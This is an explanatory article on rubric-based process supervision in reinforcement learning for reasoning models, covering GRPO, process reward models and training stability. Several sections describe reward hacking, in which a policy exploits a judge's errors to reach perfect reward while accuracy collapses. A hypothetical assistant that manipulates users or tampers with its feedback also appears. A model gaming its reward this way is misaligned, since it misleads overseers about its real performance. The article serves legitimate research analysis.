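# Rubric-based process supervision as a stabilizer of reinforcement learning for reasoning

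## Rewards, advantages and what a stable training run looks like

Rubric-based process supervision is a technique for training language models to reason. While one model learns to solve problems, a second model grades the reasoning in its solutions against written criteria, and the grade feeds into the training reward. The more common reward depends only on the final answer. It is easy to compute and hard to exploit, but it gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound derivation, and in long runs it often stops providing much training signal. Grading the reasoning can help with both problems, but it can also make training fail, so much of the subject concerns when the extra reward helps.

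### How the training works

Language models write text in tokens (words or pieces of words), sampling each one from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities by trial and error, without giving the model solutions to imitate. Given a mathematics problem, the model in training, called the policy, writes several complete solutions, called rollouts. Because the policy samples tokens at random, the rollouts differ, and usually some reach the right answer while others don't. A program compares each final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make rollouts that scored better than the others for that problem more probable and the rest less probable. The cycle repeats with fresh problems for hundreds or thousands of steps. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and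 colleagues, 2026) used 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, for a total of 1,024 solutions to score per step.

To say how far a rollout beat the others, the algorithm needs a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older standard method, gets one from a value model, a second network about as large as the policy that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares the rollouts with each other. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for one problem and gives rollout i, with reward r_i, the advantage

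A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update and its size sets the strength.

Take a group of eight rollouts in which three reach the right answer. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. The squared deviations average 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 0.234, so the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. Apart from rounding, three times 1.29 equals five times 0.77, so the upward and downward pushes balance over the group. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation would get 0.518 and slightly smaller advantages.)

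A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are correct. If only one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65; if seven succeed, each gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. More generally, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group. That is one reason to sample many responses, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. When all the rollouts in a group receive the same reward, the group is called uniform, and it produces no update because every advantage is zero.

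Dividing by the standard deviation is popular, but its value is not settled. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that the division works as an adaptive step size, taking smaller steps on problems where the objective curves more sharply, and they prove that it speeds up convergence under some simplifying assumptions. In their experiments on two sets of mathematics problems, the division improved results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but at 7 billion parameters they could not distinguish it statistically from the alternatives.

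The division also erases the scale of the scores, which matters a great deal for graded rewards. Seven rollouts with a score of 1 and one with a score of 0.5 produce exactly the same advantages as seven right answers and one wrong one. A small difference or error in grading can therefore produce as large an update as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

GRPO applies the advantage token by token. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the policy being updated to its probability under the policy that generated the rollout, then averages over tokens and rollouts. Training increases this average. A clip on the ratio, set at 20% in either direction in the runs by Tan and colleagues, removes the incentive to move a token's probability much further in a single update. The original version of GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference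 copy of the model. Tan and colleagues set that penalty to zero, as did He, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

With an outcome reward, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. In the example, the decisive substitution, the arithmetic slip that happened to cancel out, and the word "therefore" all receive +1.29. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that GRPO in this form has no way to assign credit between steps.

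In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters by sampling 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and having every step judged separately. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of steps were wrong but would still have received a positive update. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of steps were correct but would have received a negative one. Half of the solutions with a right answer (194 of 388) contained at least one wrong step. Some of these errors average out over many groups, since good steps appear more often in rollouts that succeed, but an outcome reward will still reinforce a bad habit that reliably ends in the right answer.

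### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward depends on the quality of the reasoning. Process supervision means training on process rewards or on labels for the reasoning. Designers can independently choose how much text each score covers and what produces the score, so process supervision set-ups can differ considerably.

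A score can cover the whole solution or a single step. Either kind of score can come from a learned process reward model (PRM) or from a judge. A learned PRM is a network trained on labelled steps, while a judge is a general language model that reads the solution alongside a written rubric. Learned PRMs came first, but Xie and colleagues object that they need a lot of human annotation and return a number with no explanation. A judge with a rubric needs no labelled steps. Much of the confusion starts because people also call a judge with a rubric a PRM, so the term doesn't reliably indicate whether anyone scored individual steps.

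| | Trained reward model | Judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole solution | *DeepSeekMath*, outcome-supervised runs (the model learned from answer correctness, so this is closer to an outcome reward) | Tan and colleagues: a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| A score for each step | *DeepSeekMath*, process-supervised runs | Xie and colleagues: the judge ties each rubric item to one step |

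GRPO can use a score for the whole solution directly, and every token in the solution still gets the same advantage. Scores for single steps need a different calculation. In *DeepSeekMath*, the algorithm normalizes all the step scores in a group together and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward, so early tokens are also credited or blamed for later steps. Xie and colleagues instead compare each step with the same-numbered step in the other rollouts and apply the result only to that step's tokens.

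### A rubric for one problem

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a structured set of evaluation criteria and write the reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here x is the problem, y the response, c_k the k-th criterion, w_k its weight, and s the judge's score on that criterion. This is the checklist form, but a rubric can also describe grade levels, from which the judge picks one. Tan and colleagues use three: 1 for a completely correct solution with every step clearly shown, 0.5 for a generally correct solution that omits details or contains minor errors, and 0 for fatal errors or severe omissions. Their judge receives the problem, a reference solution and the rollout, then writes an analysis followed by the grade.

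For the equation √(x + 6) = x, whose only solution is 3, a rubric of this kind might read:

- **1:** Squares both sides, solves x² − x − 6 = 0 correctly, and rejects x = −2 because it fails in the original equation.
- **0.5:** Solves the quadratic correctly and answers 3, but drops x = −2 without giving a reason.
- **0:** Reaches 3 by guessing or through an invalid step, or gives any other answer.

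Suppose the eight rollouts from the earlier example were attempts at this equation, and the three correct ones score 1, 0.5 and 0 under the rubric. The third is an unsound correct solution, which reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning (some papers call this a false positive). With rewards from the answer checker, all three get an advantage of +1.29. With the rubric scores in the same formula, and 0 for the five wrong answers, they get +2.33, +0.90 and −0.54. The unsound solution now has the same advantage as the wrong answers, as the designer intended.

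But suppose the judge also mistakes one of the five wrong rollouts for a perfect one. This false pass gives the rollout an advantage of +1.60, so the policy learns to produce more like it. A program that compares final answers would rarely make this mistake, but a language model reading half a page of plausible algebra might well make it. Training also gives the policy many thousands of chances to produce rollouts that the judge wrongly passes.

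### What "stable" means

Researchers use "instability" and "collapse" for different events. He and colleagues use "advantage collapse" for groups that have become uniform, which can happen while accuracy is still rising. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies models trained as agents, describes a family of degradation phenomena that still lacks a uniform definition. It uses "reasoning collapse" mainly for explanations that turn into templates and lose their connection to the task. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a general definition. It calls learning stable if the model keeps learning something useful from successive updates, the policy neither drifts too far nor stops exploring, and the gradients still have an effect. This definition seems right, but a chart can't show directly whether a training run meets it.

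Held-out accuracy, meaning accuracy on problems kept out of training, can stop improving in three ways. In a plateau, it stays level. In a slow decline, it falls a few points below its peak over hundreds of steps. In a training collapse, it falls sharply and does not recover.

Tan and colleagues saw both kinds of decline in the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Under the outcome reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a benchmark of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090, or about one point per hundred steps. Under the rubric score alone, accuracy climbed to 44.0% over the first 300 steps and later fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps. The two runs need different fixes because the outcome reward gave the model too little signal, while the rubric score gave it plenty of signal in the wrong direction.

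A slow decline can also be the early part of a collapse, so even one that seems gentle is worth examining closely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) tracked the probability that a tool-using model assigned to correct responses during GRPO training. The probability was flat at first, then fell slowly between roughly steps 60 and 120 while rewards kept rising and the gradients looked normal. After that, it dropped sharply as the gradients exploded. These stages describe likelihood, so they may not match the stages on an accuracy chart.

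At least one paper defines collapse numerically. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which trains models to reason in fewer tokens, counts a run as collapsed when accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 consecutive steps and the mean length of the reasoning falls below a threshold, for instance 500 tokens on the MATH-500 benchmark. A fixed criterion is much better than an impression, but this one does not transfer well to other runs. In the rubric-only run by Tan and colleagues, responses grew to about 6,500 tokens, so the run would not have met the length condition even though accuracy was 2.4%. Using the accuracy condition alone could count too much as collapse. A fall from 46.3% to 43.0% is a 7% loss relative to the peak, so if the 5% is relative, a slow decline would qualify once accuracy had stayed that low for 200 steps.

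A useful definition of stability combines several measurements. In a stable run, held-out accuracy does not fall after its peak, the share of rollouts with zero advantage does not keep rising, and responses grow longer only if accuracy also grows. Reward and held-out accuracy move together, and runs with other random seeds give similar results.

Final accuracy matters as much as peak accuracy, because the best checkpoint alone doesn't show any later decline. Tan and colleagues compared outcome-only training with their own method, which combines the outcome reward with a rubric score. The gap between the two methods was 5.0 points at their peaks and 8.3 points at the last step.

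The share of rollouts with zero advantage needs its own curve because the usual curves don't show it. In the same outcome-only run, it rose from about 40% to 69%. He and colleagues track a related measure, the share of groups whose rewards have practically no spread, and point out that loss and accuracy can look steady while the updates stop having any effect. Across 245 training configurations, the average of this share over the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. That figure probably overstates the measure's value, because the configurations differed in model size and problem difficulty. Larger models generally had both fewer uniform groups and higher accuracy, so some of the correlation would appear even if uniform groups did no harm. The measure is still worth tracking as an early warning, since GRPO already computes the numbers needed for it.

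Response length is informative only alongside accuracy. In the rubric-only run, responses grew longer while accuracy fell. The combined method of Tan and colleagues also produced long responses, about 4,600 tokens late in training, but its accuracy had risen to about 52%. The efficiency training in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* carries the opposite risk, that reasoning shrinks until it no longer supports the answer.

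A widening gap between reward and accuracy is the most direct sign of reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without doing the task better. In the rubric-only run, the training reward climbed to 1.0, a perfect score, while accuracy on OlympiadBench was close to zero. Some gap is normal because training and test problems differ in difficulty, but reward that rises while held-out accuracy falls is a warning sign.

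Measuring variation between seeds takes a lot of compute because each seed requires another full training run. Tan and colleagues report three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points for outcome-only GRPO on OlympiadBench, so a difference of five points is well outside that noise. But a small spread in accuracy is weak evidence about how often training collapses. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* describes two runs of one configuration that differed only in the random seed. One held 84.4% accuracy and had cut its token use by 59% at step 1,200, while the other collapsed midway. If a recipe collapses in a quarter of runs, there is a 42% chance that none of three seeds will collapse.

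## What the first process-supervision experiments showed

The first researchers to compare process and outcome supervision, in papers from 2022 and 2023, wanted to know whether grading each step of a solution leads to more right answers, or at least to sounder reasoning, than grading only the answer. They were not studying stability. Their papers support the use of process rewards in reinforcement learning less directly than their reputation suggests, because in the best-known experiment the model that wrote the solutions never trained on the step scores.

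### Two kinds of error in school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches by training a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with integer answers. They measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step, which human raters estimated by checking 200 correctly answered problems per model. The researchers kept the two rates separate because a program easily catches wrong answers but misses bad reasoning behind a right answer, which matters if, for example, a student is going to read the solution.

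Some models were first trained to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which counts as process supervision because the model copies every step. The others started from the base model with five worked examples in the prompt, the only human solutions they were given.

Several models then went through expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the policy generates many solutions, a rule selects some of them, and the policy learns to imitate those. In final-answer RL, the rule selected solutions with the right answer. A second version selected whichever of 96 solutions scored highest under an outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer. In a third version, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each next step, a learned process reward model (PRM) selected one, and the policy continued from there.

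The ORM and the PRM were both language models that made a prediction after every step, and they differed only in their training labels. For the ORM, every step of a solution had the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. For the PRM, raters marked the first major mistake, which was a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

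At test time, each policy wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The main results were:

| Training of the policy | How the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer RL from the prompted model | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
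| Final-answer RL from the prompted model | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| RL against the ORM from the prompted model | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then RL against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Supervising the outcome did nearly as well on final answers as supervising the process (error rates of 23.5% and 22.3%), with a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But it led to much worse reasoning. One solution from the final-answer RL model multiplied six face masks a day by two because "there are 2 days in a day", and still reached the correct answer of 12.

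The reasoning figures are noisy, though. The 19.8% is an average over raters. It would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater were enough. With this much noise, the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% in the last two rows is not meaningful.

All the results in the table also benefit from choosing among 96 samples, so they are a poor measure of the policy on its own. When the policy wrote a single solution, taking the most probable token each time, final-answer error was 41.1% after imitation, 35.0% after further final-answer RL, 34.4% after RL against the PRM and 31.2% after RL against the ORM. By this measure, RL against the PRM was barely better than final-answer RL. The PRM may have had too little data. The researchers trained the ORM on 96 sampled solutions for each of about 7,100 problems, several hundred times as many solutions as the raters labelled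 for the PRM.

The experiment could hardly have revealed a collapse, because expert iteration ran for only five rounds and Uesato and colleagues reported results from the round with the lowest final-answer error on the test set.

### Why reward models trained on answers learned to check steps

Uesato and colleagues trained the ORM only on outcome labels, yet using it to select solutions cut the imitation model's reasoning error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Reasoning error counts only solutions with right answers, so rejecting wrong answers can't alone explain the drop. The ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the outcome labels only 77% of the time.

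Their explanation is that checking a step is easier than solving the problem. To predict directly whether a final answer such as "12" is right, the network would have to work out the answer internally. Detecting an error in a line of arithmetic takes less computation. On GSM8K, a wrong line usually leads to a wrong answer, so training on outcomes pushes the network towards checking lines.

The labels account for part of the gap. If a solution goes well for three steps and fails at the fourth, the outcome label for step two is "incorrect". But nothing in the first two steps indicates the coming failure, so a sensible predictor outputs "correct", which matches the human label. This can't explain the whole gap, because the researchers found a similar pattern when they looked only at the final step, where there is nothing left to predict.

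The result explains why training against the ORM, starting from the prompted model, reduced reasoning error to 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for training directly on final answers. The ORM gave the policy a kind of process feedback, even though nobody had labelled the steps. An answer-checking program can't do this because it doesn't read the steps. Most current runs use such a program, so the low reasoning errors of the ORM-trained policies don't carry over to those runs.

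Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from mathematics, where the outcome reward model (ORM) learned to check steps because bad steps rarely produced right answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the outcome. For example, a system that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings, and an ORM trained on those ratings would learn to favour manipulation.

### Step labels for harder problems

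GSM8K solutions are short, so step-level feedback can add little. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) moved the comparison to MATH, a set of competition problems that need longer solutions. Most later work on PRMs builds on this paper, which OpenAI first released as a preprint in May 2023.

A generator fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line, and human labellers marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous steps, such as those that are technically valid but misleading. The labellers stopped at the first negative step, which keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple because the two kinds of label then differ only for incorrect solutions, where the step labels also show the location of the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

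Lightman and colleagues used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. Labelling at random would have wasted much of this effort, because many wrong solutions are obviously wrong and the PRM learns little from them. They favoured solutions that the latest PRM rated highly but that ended in the wrong answer, since each must contain a mistake the PRM missed. In smaller-scale experiments, they estimated that this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling at random.

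To compare complete solutions, the PRM's step scores have to become one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the predicted probabilities that each step is correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

The product of the step probabilities estimates the probability that the whole solution contains no mistake. With step probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, the score is 0.90, and if the second step drops to 0.20, the score falls to 0.19. The product also favours short solutions, because three steps at 0.95 score 0.86 but ten such steps score 0.60. Several later papers avoid this by using the lowest step score instead.

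The main test was best-of-N selection. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each method picked one. The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems, the ORM for 72.4% and majority voting for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

The two reward models had trained on different solutions, since active learning had shaped only the PRM's data, so this comparison alone doesn't settle which kind of label is better. Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison at smaller scale. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on the same solutions with either step labels or outcome labels. The models trained on step labels still performed better. Outcome labels also worked better when the large PRM supplied them than when an answer checker did, which suggests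 that the checker's labels were worse because they counted solutions with faulty reasoning as correct when the final answer was right.

*DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate that about 20% of the human step labels in PRM800K are wrong, even though trained annotators labeled the steps carefully.

Lightman and colleagues trained reward models and tested how well these models chose among finished solutions from a fixed generator. The 78.2% result is good evidence that step labels make a better selector, but it is not evidence about training stability because the experiments did not train the generator by reinforcement learning.

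### The case for process supervision as an alignment method

Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is good for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. An outcome reward can reinforce any process that reaches the outcome, including one that people would reject if they saw it. A process reward directly reinforces reasoning that people have endorsed, which should also keep the reasoning easier to follow. Safer methods often reduce performance, which gives developers a reason to avoid them. In these experiments, process supervision looked safer and also performed better, so Lightman and colleagues describe the performance penalty as negative, at least in mathematics.

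Uesato and colleagues also argue that process supervision can avoid encouraging tampering, where a system corrupts the feedback it receives. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction over many conversations could raise that reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, when the assistant takes it, the assistant might still change what users want, but too late to affect the rating of the action that caused the change. Training would therefore not encourage the manipulation.

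I think the tampering argument is the stronger of the two, but it depends on ratings made without regard to outcomes, and much of the later work used ratings that took outcomes into account.

 

The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, although Lightman and colleagues also tested selection on physics and chemistry exam questions, where the PRM again beat the ORM. Both arguments assume that the scorer is a reliable substitute for human judgement and that the model does its important reasoning in the text. Uesato and colleagues caution that a model may do most of its reasoning internally. Rewarding the text could also make it less useful for later oversight, but neither experiment measured this effect.

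### From choosing solutions to training on the scores

Human step labels are expensive, especially for hard mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with automatic estimates of a step's quality, defined as its potential to lead to the right answer. A second language model, the completer, completes the solution from that step several times, and a program checks the answers. The hard estimate labels the step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. The soft estimate is the fraction that succeed. If two of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

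The researchers trained their PRM on about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, with hard labels based on eight continuations per step. They also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, and hard labels based on four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer matched the human labels 86% of the time. Adding continuations made the hard labels less accurate, because each extra attempt gives the completer another chance to reach the right answer despite a bad step.

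These labels reflect whether continuations from a step reach the correct answer, not whether the step is valid. In the earlier equation √(x + 6) = x, a solution might drop the false root x = −2 without explanation. Nearly every continuation will still answer 3, so the step gets a good label under either estimate, although a careful grader would mark it down. Because the PRM's step scores are learned entirely from final answers, this also weakens the tampering argument, which needs ratings that don't depend on outcomes.

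Wang and colleagues then trained policies on the step scores, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. They used Proximal Policy Optimization with a reward at the end of every step, and compared it with the same algorithm using a single ORM score at the end of the solution. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with the ORM and to 84.1% with the PRM. On MATH, it rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with the ORM and to 33.0% with the PRM. A Llama 2 model of similar size also improved with both, and the PRM beat the ORM by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH.

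*DeepSeekMath* carried the idea over to GRPO. If R is the set of step scores from all rollouts for a problem, token t of rollout i gets the advantage

A_{i,t} = Σ (r_{i,j} − mean(R)) / std(R), summed over every step j that ends at or after token t

Suppose two rollouts have step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for the first, and 0.9 and 0.5 for the second. The five scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.253, so the normalized scores are +0.79, +0.79 and −1.58 for the first rollout, and +0.79 and −0.79 for the second. Each step's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that step onward, which gives the first rollout advantages of 0, −0.79 and −1.58. Its second step scored well but still receives a negative update because a bad step follows it, which is reasonable only if the second step led to the mistake.

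The sum also depends on the number of steps. Six steps with a normalized score of +0.5 each give the opening tokens an advantage of +3, while three such steps give +1.5. A policy could therefore increase its advantage by splitting the same argument into more steps.

*DeepSeekMath* found that a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better on two benchmarks when trained with process supervision than with outcome supervision. As in *Math-Shepherd*, the outcome score came from a learned reward model, so neither comparison shows how a process reward model would do against a program that checks answers, which is the usual outcome reward today.

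Both teams also noticed that the scorer became outdated as the policy improved. Wang and colleagues had the policy write 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, before and after training. Before training, selecting by PRM score gave 37.3% accuracy and majority voting gave 35.1%. After training, selecting with the same PRM gave 41.1% and majority voting gave 42.3%. They concluded that the initial reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

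This need not be reward hacking. The ORM was not used to train that policy, but it also went from 1.3 points ahead of majority voting to 1.0 behind. Exploiting the PRM's particular errors would not obviously hurt the ORM as well, so the more likely cause is that the policy's solutions had moved away from those both reward models were trained on. The differences are also small, since 1.2 points is six problems out of 500.

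As a remedy, *DeepSeekMath* periodically generated new training data for the reward model from the current policy's solutions, mixed in 10% of the older data, and continued training both models. Two rounds of this significantly improved a 7-billion-parameter policy, with most of the gain in the first round.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without PRMs

A year later, the same company chose not to use PRMs for its main reasoning model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the original *DeepSeek-R1* report listed them among the attempts that had failed early in development. The report gave three reasons: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". The reward model then needs retraining, which takes compute and complicates the pipeline.

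The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), extends the last objection to all neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they score outcomes or processes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained using GRPO with rule-based rewards for correct answers and for the required format. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that a long run can make large gains without a process reward, but not how much a process reward would have added, because there was no comparison run with one.

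"Inevitably" is too strong given the earlier gains, but the difference in scale helps explain the disagreement. *Math-Shepherd* limited sequences to 512 tokens and *DeepSeekMath* to 1,024, and both used a coefficient of 0.04 on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training allowed up to 65,536 tokens per solution, used a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. Training could therefore move the policy much further from where it began, with far more opportunity for it to exploit a scorer's mistakes.

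*DeepSeek-R1* used reward models for general requests, where no program can check the answer. The team added these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage, because it found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking. This finding concerns a preference model, so it is only indirect evidence about process reward models.

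Only some of the objections apply fully to a judge with a rubric. A judge that grades the whole solution doesn't need a definition of a step, and a strong judge with a reference solution may assess correctness better than a small network trained on noisy labels. But the judge is still a model that makes mistakes, so the objection about reward hacking applies in full.

### Ranking a fixed set of solutions and training against a score

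The original DeepSeek-R1 report acknowledged that PRMs are good at reranking solutions. They can still fail as rewards, because reranking only uses their scores to choose among existing solutions, while reinforcement learning trains the model to raise those scores.

Suppose one solution in 10,000 is wrong but contains a pattern that makes a PRM give it the top score. If the PRM chooses among 100 candidates, the pattern appears in about 1% of problems, too rarely to affect a ranking benchmark, and the generator doesn't become more likely to produce it. In a training run with 1,024 rollouts per step, the pattern initially appears about once every ten steps. Each time, it receives a high advantage and becomes slightly more likely, so it appears more often and can come to dominate the run.

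Selection has a milder form of the same problem, since more candidates mean more chances to hit a flaw. With 1,860 candidates, the pattern in this example would appear in about 17% of problems. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with the number of candidates when a 70-billion-parameter reward model chose among them, but tended to fall when a 7-billion-parameter one did. In selection, though, the designer sets the number of candidates and can stop at 100, while training keeps searching for as long as it runs.

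Later authors have mostly accepted this concern. *VeriGate* warns that policies optimized directly on PRM outputs can exploit systematic flaws in the scorer, and this happened in later training runs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a PRM reintroduces, at the step level, the vulnerability to gaming that answer checkers had removed, and proposes programmatic checks on steps instead. Interest in step-level training has still continued. *GRPO-VPS* (2026), for example, adds what its title calls verifiable process supervision to GRPO.

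A high score on a ranking benchmark is a minimum requirement for a scorer that will supply rewards. The benchmark's solutions come from models that never trained against that scorer, so they don't show what happens when a policy learns to produce more and more of whatever the scorer rates highly. Testing a PRM or a judge for use in training requires solutions from a policy that has already trained on its scores.

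## Deciding whether an outcome-only run needs process supervision

A judge that grades reasoning slows training and gives the policy something new to exploit, so it is worth adding only if the run lacks a signal that simpler methods can't supply. The usual argument for a judge is signal exhaustion, the loss of training signal as more groups contain only responses with the same reward. Signal exhaustion is real and easy to measure, but several remedies don't require grading the reasoning.

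### How quickly the signal runs out

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p. A group of G independent rollouts is all correct with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so

P(uniform) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
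| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The figures for success rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 are the same, except that nearly all the uniform groups are then all wrong.

Average accuracy can hide a large share of uniform groups, in which every response gets the same outcome reward. If a policy solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, its average accuracy is 50%, but 66% of its groups of eight are uniform.

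Difficulty labels can be misleading too. He and colleagues chose 500 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model had solved 30–50% of the time. At those rates, the formula gives uniform results in at most 6% of groups. But when they trained the same model on these problems, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. Improvement during training could explain the all-correct groups but would hardly explain the all-wrong ones, so success rates in training must have been more spread out than the labels suggest.

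As training goes on, the share of problems with only correct rollouts tends to grow. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported this in their paper on *DAPO*, a widely used variant of GRPO. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that operate phone apps, with the greatest loss of spread where the mean reward was close to 1. This pattern probably also explains the rise in zero-advantage rollouts that Tan and colleagues measured.

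An all-correct group may simply mean that the policy has learned the problem. Still, uniform groups waste compute and leave fewer problems contributing to each update, which makes the gradient noisier.

### All-correct and all-wrong groups

Solutions in an all-correct group may still differ in quality. Suppose a judge scores six of eight correct solutions 1 and the other two 0 because their reasoning is unsound. GRPO then gives the sound solutions an advantage of +0.58 and the unsound ones −1.73. An answer checker could not teach the policy this distinction, because it would score all eight the same.

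This only works if the solutions differ in quality. If all eight are sound, any difference in their scores comes from the judge's errors or its preferences about presentation, and GRPO's normalization magnifies that difference.

When every solution in a group is wrong, a quality score can produce a positive signal only by rewarding a wrong solution. If one of eight wrong solutions scores 0.5 for a promising approach and the rest score 0, its advantage is +2.65, the same as a group's only correct solution would get. That could help on a problem the policy can't solve yet, if the approach is in fact promising. But a wrong solution can also score well because it is tidy and confident, and the policy would learn to write that way instead.

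A high share of uniform groups is a reason to consider a judge only if every rollout is correct in most of those groups. If every rollout is wrong in most of them, it is safer to start with easier problems or more rollouts.

### Cheaper remedies

The obvious fix for all-correct groups is to use harder problems. In tests across seven difficulty levels, He and colleagues found that more than 45% of groups had uniform outcomes on both the easiest and the hardest problems, compared with about 30% on problems the model solved 10–50% of the time. Staying in that range requires a steady supply of problems with checkable answers, because problems become easier for the model as it improves.

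Ge and colleagues keep the problems but change how often each one appears. Their method, IS-GRPO, selects each problem with probability proportional to the current standard deviation of its rewards, √(p(1 − p)), so a problem at p = 0.5 appears 2.3 times as often as one at 0.95. In their 7-billion-parameter runs, it stayed slightly ahead of the other methods.

Larger groups also help, but they take proportionally more compute. In tests by He and colleagues, going from two rollouts to eight cut the share of groups whose rollouts all received the same reward from 52% to 20%, though accuracy improved little beyond six. On a problem the model solves 99% of the time, all the rollouts in a group of 64 still succeed about half the time.

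Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the policy's token choices more random, requires no extra resources. It cut the share of uniform groups from 46% to 8%, but accuracy peaked at moderate temperatures, where more groups were uniform. So a low share doesn't by itself mean training is going well.

Dynamic sampling is the best-known remedy. Yu and colleagues discard every uniform group and keep generating new groups until the batch is full of problems with at least one right and one wrong rollout. If a share u of groups is uniform, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − u) times as many rollouts, or about three times as many at 66%. They found that the extra sampling barely affected total training time, because generation time depends mostly on a few very long responses and the model needed fewer training steps.

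In one set of experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, dynamic sampling raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the changes tested. It was the last change added, though, so the gain may depend on the earlier ones.

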